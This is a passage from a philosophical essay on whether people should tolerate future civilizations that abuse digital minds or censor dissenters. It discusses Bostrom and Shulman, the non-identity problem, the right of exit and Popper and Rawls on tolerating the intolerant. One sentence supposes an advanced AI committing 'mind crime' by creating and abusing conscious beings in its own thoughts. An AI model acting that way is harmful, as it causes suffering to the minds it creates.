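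Unlike children, animals can never be consulted, even as adults. Feinberg's version of the harm principle covers harm to "persons", which seems to exclude them. But Mill wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* that the reasons for protecting children by law apply "not less strongly" to animals. The Cambridge philosopher William Whewell thought he could refute Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, by pointing out that his theory obliged people to consider the pleasures and pains of other animals as much as those of humans. In *A Defense of Bentham*, Mill was astonished that anyone would regard this as an objection. He thought Bentham had anticipated a better morality, which was only beginning to appear in laws against cruelty to animals.

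On Bentham's view, any being that can suffer is a moral patient, whatever its intelligence or species. Bostrom and Shulman propose extending this to machines. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, what they are made of and how they came to exist should not affect their moral status. They mention possible exceptions. Mary Anne Warren, for instance, thought that babies and pets gain moral status from their relationships with people. But such relationships raise a being's status above the level its mental capacities alone would justify, so this exception would not support citizens who want to lower the workers' status.

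Carlsmith doubts that consciousness should matter so much morally. He imagines aliens who decide that humans are not "schmonscious" because our introspection lacks some precise structure that they consider essential. We would hope that they still asked whether we mattered for other reasons. He leans towards giving some consideration to any sophisticated agent with preferences, conscious or not, but admits that he would need to say much more about which agents qualify. If he is right, there are more moral patients than Bentham thought. Beings that suffer would still be among them, which is enough to show that the cruel civilization harms moral patients.

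### Digital minds on private computers

Carlsmith thinks that owning a computer would no more entitle someone to abuse a digital mind on it than owning a house entitles them to abuse a child there, even though a computer in somebody's bedroom seems as clearly private property as a stack of paperclips in the garage.

The scale of this harm could be very large. According to Bostrom and Shulman, a mind that runs twice as fast has the same experience in half the time, and two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. At a thousand times human speed, a machine's owner could put a mind through a year of misery in about nine hours and then repeat it, without anyone outside hearing. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, and that it may need something like child protection services for them.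 An advanced AI might also commit what they call mind crime, by creating and abusing conscious beings within its own thoughts, so protection might have to extend to those thoughts.

Liberals have good reason to be alarmed by the idea of looking inside every computer for suffering, because Hanson's value totalitarians, who would supervise everything that shapes their descendants' values, would want to look there too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of everything else. Its code could be public, so that anyone could check what it does. They add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. The inspector would look for suffering rather than bad values, so the pi-reciters would have nothing to fear from it.

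That safeguard depends on who writes the inspector's instructions. A government that could search every machine for suffering could later use the same access to look for heresy. Ordinary child protection carries a similar risk on a smaller scale, but officials usually visit a home because they suspect something, rather than watching every home all the time. Monitoring only hardware powerful enough to run a mind would be safer, though this would help less if every telephone could one day run one.

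### Beings who would not otherwise exist

The citizens' best remaining defence is that the workers owe their lives to the practice. If the citizens gave it up, they would build no more workers. And if a typical worker suffers a good deal but has a life still worth living, it is hard to say how the practice makes her worse off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on when their parents conceive them, because a different egg or sperm would have produced a different child. Choices that seem to harm future people therefore often determine who will exist. Someone whose life is worth living cannot complain that such a choice made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* includes an example from Gregory Kavka that is similar to the cruel civilization.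 A couple agrees, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused, they would very probably have had a different child or none. Kavka called what they did outrageous, but it is not obvious whom they made worse off.

This defence covers the decision to create someone, but not how others treat her afterwards. Once a worker exists, the citizens could let her rest, and if they don't, she is worse off than she would have been. Similarly, the rich man could free the slave. The defence therefore applies fully only when the suffering is inseparable from the life, as with a kind of mind that cannot run without pain. It also requires that the life be worth living. Most philosophers agree that it is wrong to create someone whose life is worse than nothing. Heyd disagrees because he thinks that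 nobody can compare a life with never existing, so even a dreadful life is no worse for the person who has it.

Suppose the citizens build minds that cannot run without pain but whose lives are, on balance, slightly better than not existing. Feinberg considers human parents who knowingly conceive a child with a serious disability. Unless the child would be better off dead, he says, it cannot complain that they wronged it. Because "the harm principle won't stretch that far", a law against what the parents did would have to punish immorality as such, which Feinberg opposes. By the same reasoning, the citizens could manufacture billions of these minds without harming any of them.

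Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, shows that the puzzle rests on three assumptions, of which we can keep only two:

1. The act is wrong.
2. An act can be wrong only if it wrongs some particular person.
3. An act can wrong a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

David Boonin gives up the first and concludes that such acts are not wrong, provided that the lives are worth living. Total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of wellbeing, give up the second. They can criticize the citizens for making unhappy minds if they could have made happy ones. But they must also favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one, if the sum is larger. Parfit found that conclusion repugnant. Total utilitarians would have to commend the citizens for building more and more minds in pain, so long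 as each life was barely worth living and the total kept rising.

Magnusson rejects the third assumption, using an example from James Woodward. An airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Magnusson argues that parents can likewise wrong a child by creating it in conditions that cannot meet its basic needs, even if the child has no better alternative. Children have rights to care, food and protection once they are born, and he argues that these imply a right to be born where others can fulfil them. This is his reply to some critics who say that philosophers invented the right to be born in such conditions just to solve the puzzle.

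Parfit suggested that people in this position would be glad to exist and would therefore waive any complaint. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) reply that this gladness shows only that the victim is better off existing, given that someone has wronged her. Smith, for example, is presumably very glad that he missed the flight, but he has not forgiven the airline for its policy.

Magnusson's solution fits the argument from victims who have no say better than the other solutions do, because under it the victim herself has a complaint. It does not specify how good a life must be, and he admits that people can reasonably disagree about that. Mill suggested a standard in 1859, when he wrote that giving someone a life without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" was a crime against that being. But in a society where most minds are suffering workers, the ordinary chances are poor, so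 a standard based on the average would excuse the worst societies. Basic needs are a better measure. Descendants might set their own minimum far above ours and decide that most human births up to now were wrongs.

### What toleration can cover

In the original test case the citizens know that the workers suffer. Real descendants who treated some beings badly would probably defend their conduct. They might deny that the beings feel anything, admit the feelings but deny that they matter, or agree that they matter but think something else matters more.

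People today disagree about which beings are conscious. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky doubts whether pigs are, while Bostrom and Shulman think that pigs, dogs, monkeys and crows are more likely than not conscious. Descendants may know far more about consciousness than we do, and if they had good evidence that their workers feel nothing, we should be slow to contradict them. But the citizens want cheap labour, which gives them a motive to reach that conclusion, and if they are honestly mistaken, the workers suffer just as much. Carlsmith thinks we should err on the side of including beings when we are unsure. We could reasonably tolerate the descendants' opinion and their research, and perhaps their use of the workers too if the evidence were strong and open to challenge by anyone, but we could not reasonably tolerate a refusal to investigate.

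The citizens might instead admit that the workers suffer but not care. For Williams, the independence of a person who holds a bad belief is a reason for toleration. This is a much stronger reason to let the citizens hold and publish their opinion than to let them act on it, because the workers' suffering is not part of the citizens' independence.

There is more room for toleration when descendants care about the suffering but think some other good outweighs it. We often make such judgments, as when we test medicines on animals. Suppose descendants ran a few short, painful experiments on digital minds to cure a disease that affected all such minds. Someone might object and still accept that they had made a serious decision about a hard problem. It would be different if they made minds actually grieve to improve an opera. Bostrom and Shulman allow that limited harms to digital minds may be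 acceptable where similar harms to humans or animals would be, but they rule out creating suffering minds for entertainment. They also expect harm to digital minds to be harder to justify, since it may be easier to design a digital mind that does the job without suffering.

### Extreme suffering

Some philosophers deny that anything could outweigh the worst suffering. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argues that lifelong bliss for any number of people could not justify letting one person endure lifelong torture. Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), gives overriding importance to preventing extreme suffering, which roughly means suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable. If they are right, the cruel civilization cannot make up for such suffering by making its citizens happier or producing wonderful music.

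This view is attractive because the happiness that supposedly makes up for a worker's agony goes to other people, and she gets nothing from it. A total utilitarian thinks that enough happiness would still make up for her pain. If the cruel civilization had enough happy citizens, he would have to call it a good outcome, though he could still regret that they had not found a painless way to run it.

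But the overriding view seems to imply that an empty universe would be better than a flourishing one in which a single person suffers unbearably, and any large population will probably include such a person. Opponents often add that people who believed this would want to kill everyone. Some defenders reply, as Carlsmith mentions, that classical utilitarianism has the same problem, because in theory it would require replacing us all with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. That is a fair reply to a classical utilitarian, but it doesn't make either theory less frightening. Vinding urges people who share his view to cooperate with those who don't.

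It is also hard to say where suffering becomes extreme enough to override everything else. Pain varies in intensity by small degrees, so if no amount of milder pain can be as bad as one case of extreme suffering, then at some point a barely noticeable difference in intensity must matter more than any number of victims. Giving very intense pain great but finite weight avoids this problem, but it implies that some quantity of goods could compensate for torture.

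A liberal can object to the cruel civilization without settling this dispute. People weigh suffering against other goods in their own lives, as mountaineers and mothers do, and we usually respect their decisions even when we would have chosen differently. We can do so without letting them decide how much agony another person should bear for their sake. We could therefore tolerate a civilization whose members accept terrible pain for their own art, and still object to one that forces its workers to suffer for art. The dispute does matter when some suffering is unavoidable and people must choose between, say, a large happy population with a few victims and a much smaller one with none.

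### Are we any better?

Descendants could fairly ask what entitles us to judge them, because if chickens can suffer, our own civilization is already cruel by this section's argument. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations counts more than 80 billion land animals killed for food each year, the great majority of them chickens. There is no official count of fish, which it records by weight. Many of the chickens spend their short lives in crowded sheds. None of them had a say in this, and most exist only because people wanted to eat them.

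One response is that chickens matter less than the manufactured workers, who might be as intelligent as we are. Perhaps chickens do matter less, but the citizens could say the same about workers less intelligent than themselves. A better response is that failing to meet a standard does not show that the standard is wrong. A parent who smokes may be a hypocrite when she tells her child not to, but she can still be right that smoking is bad for the child.

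The objection does give us some reason to doubt our own judgment. Mill observed that ages are no more infallible than individuals, and that later ages will reject many opinions that are now widely held. We benefit from cheap meat, just as the citizens benefit from cheap labour, so we should suspect ourselves of the same bias. Mill still thought fallible people could act, since governments that have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars still have to make decisions about taxes and war. He thought we could act on an opinion if everyone remained free to contest it, because only that freedom gives us any right to rely on it.

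So we can object to what the cruel citizens do, as long as we let them answer and hold ourselves to the same standard. They might answer, rightly, that we make animals suffer on our farms.

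## Whether a right to leave is enough protection

The workers in the cruel civilization cannot leave it, which makes their position much worse. If everyone in a harsh society could leave, an outsider might reasonably suppose that those who stayed had their reasons. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, defends a theory of toleration based on this idea. He wrote about minority communities, but his theory would also require us to put up with a great deal from descendants.

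### The liberal archipelago

Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares a free society to a group of islands. Each island is a self-governing community, and the sea between them is mutual toleration. According to Policy's review of the book, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), such a society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, although any one island may be thoroughly illiberal. Outsiders are not allowed to reform an illiberal island, but they don't have to support it. It gets no subsidies or exemptions from the general law, and it declines if its members lose interest.

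For Kukathas, leaders have legitimate authority only while their members go along with it and could go elsewhere. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’ in the Political Theory*, quotes him as calling the right to leave an individual's "only fundamental right", which holds whether or not the community recognises it. All other rights either follow from it or are the community's to grant. Kukathas bases this scheme on freedom of conscience rather than autonomy because some communities do not value autonomy.

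He sets few conditions for the freedom to leave. Nobody may force a member to stay, and there must be a wider society open to people who want to join it. He considers the second condition the most important, as Ben-Porath (2010) notes in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*. A woman whose upbringing has taught her never to want another life is still free in his sense, because he thinks freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, not on how they came to have them.

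Kukathas admits that his view has a serious drawback, since it lets a community discriminate by sex or race, silence its members and keep girls out of school. The reviewer in *Policy* disagrees with him partly over groups that refuse their children medical care. Kukathas does let a court annul a forced marriage if the bride appeals, since a community can't expect the wider society to enforce its customs against her. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, notes that Kukathas also once said liberal prohibitions on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment would bind every group. Green finds this exception unmotivated. If a right to leave is enough protection, these prohibitions seem unnecessary, and if it isn't, other kinds of treatment may need to be prohibited too.

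### The people least able to go

Churches and clubs restrict their members in ways that would clearly be unjust if a state did the same, and members who complain may hear that they should "love it or leave it". Few people would accept that answer from a government that censored newspapers but kept the border open. One explanation is that leaving a country is too hard. Green points out that this excuses a group's restrictions only if leaving the group is so much less risky than leaving a country that its members need no other rights. Kukathas had replied that people may freely take large risks, which is true but does not compare the risks of leaving a group with those of leaving a country.

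For someone in a community that organises all of life, leaving may well be harder than emigrating. An emigrant can usually take her savings with her, telephone her mother and pray as she always has. Hutterites, who hold their property in common, may not have any savings to take. Green cites a Canadian case in which two Hutterites sued for a share of the communal assets after their colony expelled them. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in order to protect the group's religious autonomy.

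Leaving is harder for some members than for others. Political theorists use the term "minorities within minorities" for vulnerable people inside a minority group, such as dissenters in a small sect or women in a patriarchal one. The American political philosopher Susan Moller Okin agreed with Kukathas that the right to leave must override any right of the group, but she denied that it protects girls and women enough. They often have the most reason to leave and the least ability to do so. When outsiders don't intervene in a community, its elite, which is usually male, stays in charge. A girl who has learned from birth that she is inferior may go along with nearly anything, and her compliance is evidence of the group's power over her, not of its legitimacy. A bride could ask a court to annul her marriage, but she would first have to defy the family she lives with.

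Fagan takes an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. The law lets them divorce, but Saharso argues that many have grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that a woman becomes a mature adult through marriage. Their parents would also share the disgrace if they took a divorced daughter back. Fagan asks what such women are supposed to exit into. He thinks the theory can deal with a community that forbids something or threatens to banish people, but not with a woman who would lose her sense of who she is by leaving.

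This objection has limits, because some abused wives do leave, as Fagan acknowledges, and a person may change her sense of who she is and be glad of it. But even they need more than a law that permits them to leave. They need somewhere to go, and Fagan adds in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that they also need resources and people willing to accept a former outsider.

Children can't leave until they are older, and by then it may be too late. A six-year-old who dies because her parents refused treatment never gets to use the right to leave, and an eighteen-year-old who cannot read will find it hard to use. The reviewer in Policy thinks that everyone must therefore have an education, and that the state should be able to "exit the child" when parents fall below a minimum standard of care. De Vries, whose dissertation defends letting minority cultures be illiberal if adults have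 a realistic chance to leave, would also forbid practices that severely harm children. But he doubts that a commitment to individual freedom alone can justify the ban. The objection has to come from something like the harm principle, because hurting a child is wrong mainly for reasons other than her inability to leave.

### Who would enforce it?

Kukathas grants that his theory tolerates the inequalities of power that Okin describes, but he denies that giving the state more power is a good remedy. If a few people can dominate a village, they are also better placed than their victims to take control of the government. Even where different people run the government, elites often have more in common with one another than with everybody else.

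He gives the example of Australia, where for decades mostly well-intentioned officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. They thought the children would escape stigma and get an education. The policy traumatised the children and their parents, and governments only began to abandon it in the 1970s.

On upbringing, he replies that outsiders who dismiss a woman's wishes because her community shaped them take away what little say she has. He argues that when people go along with a custom, outsiders have a reason to be especially careful before overriding it, though he does not claim that going along amounts to full consent. He also doubts that any law could help a bride who does not want to marry but sincerely believes it is her duty.

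Kukathas's worry about central power is more serious in a larger society. A government able to enforce liberal rules on every inhabited planet would be as open to abuse as one that searched every computer for suffering, and nobody could leave its territory.

But Kukathas's own rule also needs an enforcer that can enter any island, though for fewer reasons than Okin would allow. If an island stops people from leaving, their right to leave has no effect until someone strong enough enforces it. He and Okin disagree about how much the enforcer should do, and the record of failed interventions does not settle this. As the reviewer in Policy says, those failures are a reason for caution but do not show that intervention is never justified.

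Ben-Porath, a theorist of education and politics, looks for ways to help leavers without entering the community. She discusses the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Many of its "lost boys", young men who had left or whom its leader had sent away, ended up unemployed or abusing drugs, and she suggests that their example may have discouraged others from leaving. Later, after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage, the Texas authorities removed 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch, in some cases against the women's stated wishes. Ben-Porath thinks the state must enforce ordinary laws against abuse. Beyond that, she wants it to focus on what she calls entrance paths, such as adult education, help with housing, and legal independence for runaway teenagers. She argues that the public should pay for these because it is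 the wider society that values the freedom to change communities.

### What it takes to leave

These cases suggest that a member can really leave only if:

1. She knows of some other way to live.
2. She is able to travel.
3. Some other society will take her in.
4. Nobody punishes her for going.

People can know about life outside their community without being prepared to live it. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie, 2005) describes the Amish custom of *rumspringa*, in which young people, at sixteen, get a year or more outside the church's rules and can try cars, alcohol and rock and roll. But the US Supreme Court has also allowed Amish parents to take their children out of the last two years of compulsory schooling. A teenager may therefore experience life outside the church without being qualified for a job that would pay for it.

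The last condition can't mean that leaving must involve no loss. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture. Parents may grieve and old friends may stop calling, and no government should forbid that. Punishment means taking away something the leaver has a claim to, such as her own savings or contact with her children. The Hutterite case is hard because the two men had worked for the colony but owned no separate part of it.

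### Leaving the intolerant civilization

The intolerant civilization, which keeps its most persistent dissenters in comfortable confinement, probably does not meet the first condition. A citizen with private doubts may never learn that anyone shares them, or that people elsewhere live differently. A few foreign books might be enough to show her this, if the censors allowed them in.

The dissenters under guard can't leave, and even for Kukathas, the comfort of their rooms makes no difference. Other citizens may be little better off. A villager can walk to the next village, but leaving a planet takes a ship, and the government may own every ship.

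A right to leave also requires somewhere to go. For Kukathas, the main condition for a substantive freedom to leave is a wider society that will receive those who go. A descendant civilization might be the only one there is, in which case its members would lack that freedom. So even the most permissive theory of toleration discussed here gives no reason to leave a worldwide orthodoxy alone. The government could set aside territory for dissenters, but giving them bare rock would just be exile.

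A government that fires people for dissent will probably treat an application to emigrate as dissent and punish the applicant. For a right to leave to protect people, the government would have to let applicants keep their jobs until they left and take their children and savings with them.

Suppose the civilization did all this, and a ship left every week for a tolerant neighbour. It would then resemble a strict religious order, which most liberals tolerate. Believers' children would still grow up hearing only one side. And a citizen who loved her city but thought its doctrine false would have to choose between living there and saying so. Leaving would free her from the censors, but it would not make discussion in the city any freer, and the rulers might welcome her departure.

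### Leaving when someone else owns the computer

The manufactured workers of the cruel civilization are much less able to use a right to leave. A child sheltered by human parents may still learn about other places from a stranger or a book. If the workers are digital minds, their designers could build one who doesn't know that other places exist and can't conceive of them.

She also couldn't leave on her own. Somebody would have to send her to another computer, which in practice means making a copy there and erasing the original. If the citizens didn't erase the original, the copy would arrive somewhere safe while the original stayed at work with the same memories and the same wish to leave. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person, but the one left behind would suffer either way. The citizens might also keep a recording of her from the week before she first asked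 to leave, and restart it each time she left to get a worker who hadn't asked yet. A right to leave would protect beings like her very little unless it included a right that nobody keep or run copies of them against their will.

A worker who left would also need a machine to run on and electricity for the rest of her life. A friendly neighbour could easily provide these for one worker, but perhaps not for a billion. It might have to store most of the refugees switched off until it had room to run them, which would be a poor way to receive them but better than leaving them in misery.

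The citizens could punish a worker who asked to leave by deleting her, or edit her so that she stopped asking. They might not need to do either if her designer had made the thought of leaving unbearable. Fagan describes some wives whose sense of themselves depends on staying. That dependence develops through years of upbringing, but a designer could build it into a worker from the start.

Even if the citizens met all four conditions, each new worker would suffer until she asked to leave and somebody acted on her request. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, an hour's delay at the emigration office would feel like about six weeks. A mind that, like a calf, could feel pain but could not form a request would be unable to use the right to leave at all.

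Many people who could leave would rather stay and have the mistreatment stop. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) criticises the debate for offering women in minority communities a choice between leaving, which they often cannot or do not want to do, and having relatives jailed, which rarely benefits them. A right to leave may still help those who stay if their leaders treat them better for fear of losing members. The cruel citizens do not fear losing workers, since they can always manufacture more.

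## Descendants who become intolerant

A citizen of the intolerant civilization who would rather dispute the official doctrine than leave needs her neighbours to tolerate her, and they refuse. The common saying that nobody has to tolerate the intolerant, which would make this civilization an easy case, could mean two different things. It could mean that intolerant people have no right to complain if others suppress them, or that others have a right to suppress them.

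### Popper's paradox of tolerance

Karl Popper did much to make the saying popular. A philosopher of Jewish origin, he left Austria in 1937 and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand. In a note to the seventh chapter, he argues that if a society tolerates even the intolerant without limit, and will not defend itself against them, they will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. He calls this the "paradox of tolerance".

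Popper meant suppression of intolerant movements as a last resort. Many people know his note on tolerance from a cartoon, which suggests that he would outlaw any movement that preaches intolerance. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* points out that the cartoon leaves out two sentences. In the first, Popper says that suppressing intolerant philosophies "would certainly be most unwise" as long as we can answer them with arguments and public opinion keeps them in check. In the second, he claims a right to use force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols".

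The cartoonist's harsher version does have a basis in Popper's note. He ends it by saying that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law", and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, as incitement to murder is. His 1981 essay *On Toleration* supports the milder reading. In it he wrote that we should let intolerant groups publish their theories freely as long as they present them as rational proposals. He said our duty to tolerate an intolerant minority ends when it begins to act violently, and that we must not put up with a serious threat either.

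Popper thought that toleration depends on reciprocity. In a 1963 lecture he told a story about a community in the Indian jungle that held all life sacred, including that of tigers, and died out because the tigers did not reciprocate. He then said that Hitler, too, had not reciprocated the toleration shown to him by the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before 1933.

In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk separates two kinds of intolerant people whom Popper's readers tend to confuse. Some beat up members of a minority or plot a coup, and a society that allows this will soon have no working laws. Others only despise the minority and say so. Mounk thinks we may criticise this second group, keep them out of our homes and forbid them to discriminate in business, but may not jail them for their beliefs. He also denies that intolerant opinions will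 win unless they are censored. Fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought interracial marriage deeply immoral, and today a large majority see nothing wrong with it, even though American law leaves bigots unusually free to speak. This change is encouraging, but it covers only a few decades.

The word "intolerant" is also easy to abuse. The cartoon uses the argument against Nazis, but Mounk quotes other writers who use it against fundamentalist Islam and immigrants from Pakistan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "paradox of drawing the limits", which arises from the idea that toleration is reciprocal and so does not extend to the intolerant. Whoever draws the line will look intolerant to the people outside it. Someone who wanted to control her descendants could call almost anything she disliked about them intolerance. That would be harder if the word covered only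 conduct, such as locking up dissenters, and not attitudes.

### Rawls's three questions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971), John Rawls imagines an intolerant religious sect in a society with a just constitution. He asks whether the sect may complain if it is not tolerated, when others may restrict it, and for what purpose.

Rawls's answers rely on the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what they believe or whether most others agree with them. He argues that they would choose equal liberty of conscience. If they let the majority persecute everyone else, they might turn out to be in the minority, and nobody who took her convictions seriously would take that risk.

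On the first question, Rawls concludes that the sect has no right to complain. A complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept, so people who would jail heretics cannot protest in good faith when someone jails them for heresy. The sect might answer that it makes no exception for itself, because it thinks everyone should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls replies that even if everyone should obey God, that doesn't entitle any person or institution to decide for others what God requires.

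An intolerant sect's lack of standing to complain does not by itself entitle others to suppress it. A burglar who has no standing to complain when someone robs him has still been robbed, and his neighbours can object. Rawls likewise says that other citizens may object whenever someone denies equal liberty without sufficient reason. They have a duty to uphold a just constitution, and the sect's intolerance does not release them from it.

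Rawls justifies restricting an intolerant sect's freedom on grounds of self-preservation. The tolerant can always make the sect respect other people's rights, but they may restrict its own freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their security and free institutions are in danger. In the preceding section of the book, he says that the danger must be reasonably certain or imminent, and that the evidence must be of a kind everybody can accept. Rousseau, for example, would not tolerate sects that taught that there was no salvation outside the church, because he thought people could not live at peace with neighbours they believed were damned. Rawls answers that experience has shown that they can.

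The third question is the purpose of any restriction, which must be to preserve equal liberty. The citizens may not silence the sect just because it deserves it. They also may not do so to increase total liberty, since Rawls forbids limiting some people's freedom for the sake of a larger total enjoyed by others. They should therefore lift the restrictions when the danger has passed.

Rawls expects citizens to need such restrictions only rarely, because people whose liberties a just constitution protects tend to become loyal to it over time. A sect member who can worship and publish like everyone else, and go to court if someone stops her, has some reason to value the rules that allow it. The exceptions he admits are a sect so strong at the start that it can impose its will at once, and one that grows so fast that loyalty has no time to develop. He calls these cases a practical dilemma that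 "philosophy alone cannot resolve".

### Is Rawls too patient?

Vicente Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), finds Rawls's optimism "empirically dubious". He says that an extremist group that fails to persuade the majority may stay on the fringe, and that its isolation may make it more radical. He argues that extremist parties helped bring down the Weimar Republic, which had let them preach and compete for power, and the Second Spanish Republic of the 1930s.

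Medina objects most to Rawls's later view, in *Political Liberalism*, that a government may suspend free political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can no longer work or protect themselves. He thinks waiting so long could be suicidal. That seems right, since the institutions that would have to act might already be failing. Medina has more sympathy for constitutional traditions that balance speech against public safety. American courts allow punishment for speech that is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and some democracies ban antidemocratic parties.

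Medina's historical examples are less decisive than they look. It is not clear that more censorship would have saved Weimar. Rawls blamed its fall on traditional elites who would not support it, and Mounk notes that its constitution allowed a good deal of censorship despite its theoretical commitment to free speech. Medina concedes that frightened officials often restrict speech more than they need to. His criticism applies best to organized movements. Ordinary life under fair laws may slowly make an intolerant congregation more tolerant, but a party with its own militia can plan to seize power before that happens.

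Other philosophers depart further from Rawls. In *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse (1965) argued that tolerance in an unjust society mostly serves those who already have power, and he called for intolerance toward prevailing policies and opinions. A generation that applied his advice to its descendants could justify controlling nearly everything they read. By contrast, Catriona McKinnon (2013) argues in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal* that a Rawlsian state should tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability.

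Even a small risk of an intolerant movement taking over adds up over many centuries. Suppose a free society has a 95% chance of avoiding a takeover each century, and that no society ever recovers from one. The chance that it is still free after twenty centuries is only about 36%. Rawls could be right about nearly every intolerant sect, and the society could still eventually lose its freedom to one of them.

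This argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody recovers from intolerance. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (2024) gives that assumption some support. In its model of a population divided into two groups, once both groups have become intolerant, no change in economic conditions makes them tolerant again. But in an earlier model, from *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (2014), tolerant populations that follow certain strategies always resist intolerant newcomers. Neither result is much evidence about real civilizations, where books and foreign visitors can also change people's views. Spain, one of Medina's examples, became a democracy again after its dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975.

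### When the other side is not yet born

Popper and Rawls wrote about toleration between people who live at the same time. If we die long before the intolerant civilization arises, its censors will never have the chance to tolerate us or refuse to.

Descendants never agreed to an arrangement in which each generation receives toleration from the one before and owes it to the next. This weakens the attempt to save reciprocity by extending it across generations, though the arrangement is an attractive picture of how free institutions survive. If someone leaves me her house, it may be generous of me to leave it to somebody else in turn, but I have not cheated her if I don't.

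Rawls's argument about complaints works better, because it depends on what the complainer believes and not on any exchange. Suppose we bury a vault of heretical books for the intolerant civilization to dig up. Its censors could hardly complain that we had tried to influence their citizens without asking, since they do the same. But the argument applies only to the censors' complaints. If we left behind a device that would cut off the whole civilization's electricity, it would also hurt the dissenters and their children, who could consistently complain.

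The self-defence argument fails more completely, because by the time our descendants act we will have no liberty for them to threaten. They may burn our books and forbid our religions, and many of us would hate to know it, but they will not be endangering our freedom. King and *Modus vivendi, Toleration and Power* suggest that toleration requires the power to interfere. If so, we will not be tolerating our descendants either, since the dead have no such power. All we can do is decide now whether to leave behind something that will interfere later.

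Rawls would let us suppress an intolerant sect only if the danger it posed were reasonably certain or imminent. A defender of early action could argue that we should suppress even a small sect today if its successors might rule a planet in a thousand years, because Rawls wants to protect free institutions as well as the people defending them, and institutions can outlive us. But we have little reason to trust such distant predictions. John Locke, who defended religious toleration in the seventeenth century, excluded Catholics and atheists because he thought they could not be relied on to keep the bonds of civil society. Rawls thinks that more experience would have shown him his mistake. Locke was wrong about his own contemporaries, and predicting which sects will produce censors in a thousand years is much harder, so we should not trust ourselves to do it.

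Rawls's test restricts only what we may do to other people's liberty, so it allows us to store dissenting books in many places and to hand on a free constitution. Rawls defends choosing liberty for one's descendants much as Schmidt does, on the grounds that they will want it whatever else they want. This applies even to a descendant who becomes a censor, since he will want to publish his own opinions.

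Popper, like Mill, also valued toleration because people are fallible, and that reason applies even when the tolerant and the intolerant never meet. The intolerant civilization may have discovered important truths that we lack, but it punishes the people most likely to notice if it is wrong. We can therefore object to its censorship without claiming to know that its doctrine is false.

### Dissenters at home

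If the ancestors are not in danger, someone else must be. In the original test case, the civilization's own dissenters are in danger. The dissenters and the censors live in the same society, so reciprocity applies between them as usual. The censors publish freely but deny others that freedom, so they would have no grounds to complain if a dissenter printed a pamphlet in secret.

The dissenters may also defend themselves. The guards would use force on anyone who tried to leave, and that counts as coercion even on Open Inquiry's reading of Popper, which sets the limit of toleration at violence. This would be true even if most citizens supported the rulers. Popper wrote that people must not submit to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it has won a majority.

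Many of the citizens sincerely want to follow the official doctrine, and they are free to do so. Rawls says a person exercises her liberty when she accepts a religious authority, even one she considers infallible, but she always keeps the right to change her mind. She cannot give up her neighbour's right to do the same.

Rawls's advice to be patient is of little use here, because he relies on a free society's institutions to win over an intolerant minority. In this civilization, the intolerant already run the institutions. If people grow loyal to arrangements that treat them well, comfortable believers may become increasingly attached to the censorship.

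We should tolerate the doctrine but not the penalties. If the believers only preached that dissenters were wicked, and dissenters kept their posts and printing presses, outsiders should leave the civilization alone, however unpleasant its sermons were. Once it locks people up for arguing, its rulers have no claim to toleration for that practice, and outsiders have a reason to help the prisoners, much as a passer-by has a reason to help someone being mugged. The help might only be shelter for those who escape. Rawls's third question still limits the helpers' aims. They could try to get the prisoners released and the presses reopened, but they should let the believers keep their temples, and their majority too if the believers can maintain it by persuasion.

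### Neighbouring societies

A second version of the civilization might have few dissenters at home but refuse to let anyone elsewhere live by another doctrine, sending fleets to close foreign schools and arrest foreign heretics. Both arguments apply here almost as Popper and Rawls intended, because the neighbours exist at the same time as the civilization and are themselves in danger. They may defend themselves rather than tolerate the raids.

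The neighbours would have a much weaker case for acting if the civilization only sent missionaries or refused to trade with unbelievers. Rawls's test rules out attacking it preventively just because its sermons are alarming, though a fleet assembling at the border would be different. (Rawls treated relations between peoples separately in later work.) If the civilization persecutes its own citizens but leaves foreigners alone, the neighbours cannot claim self-defence, and any reason they have to act must be based on the dissenters' situation.

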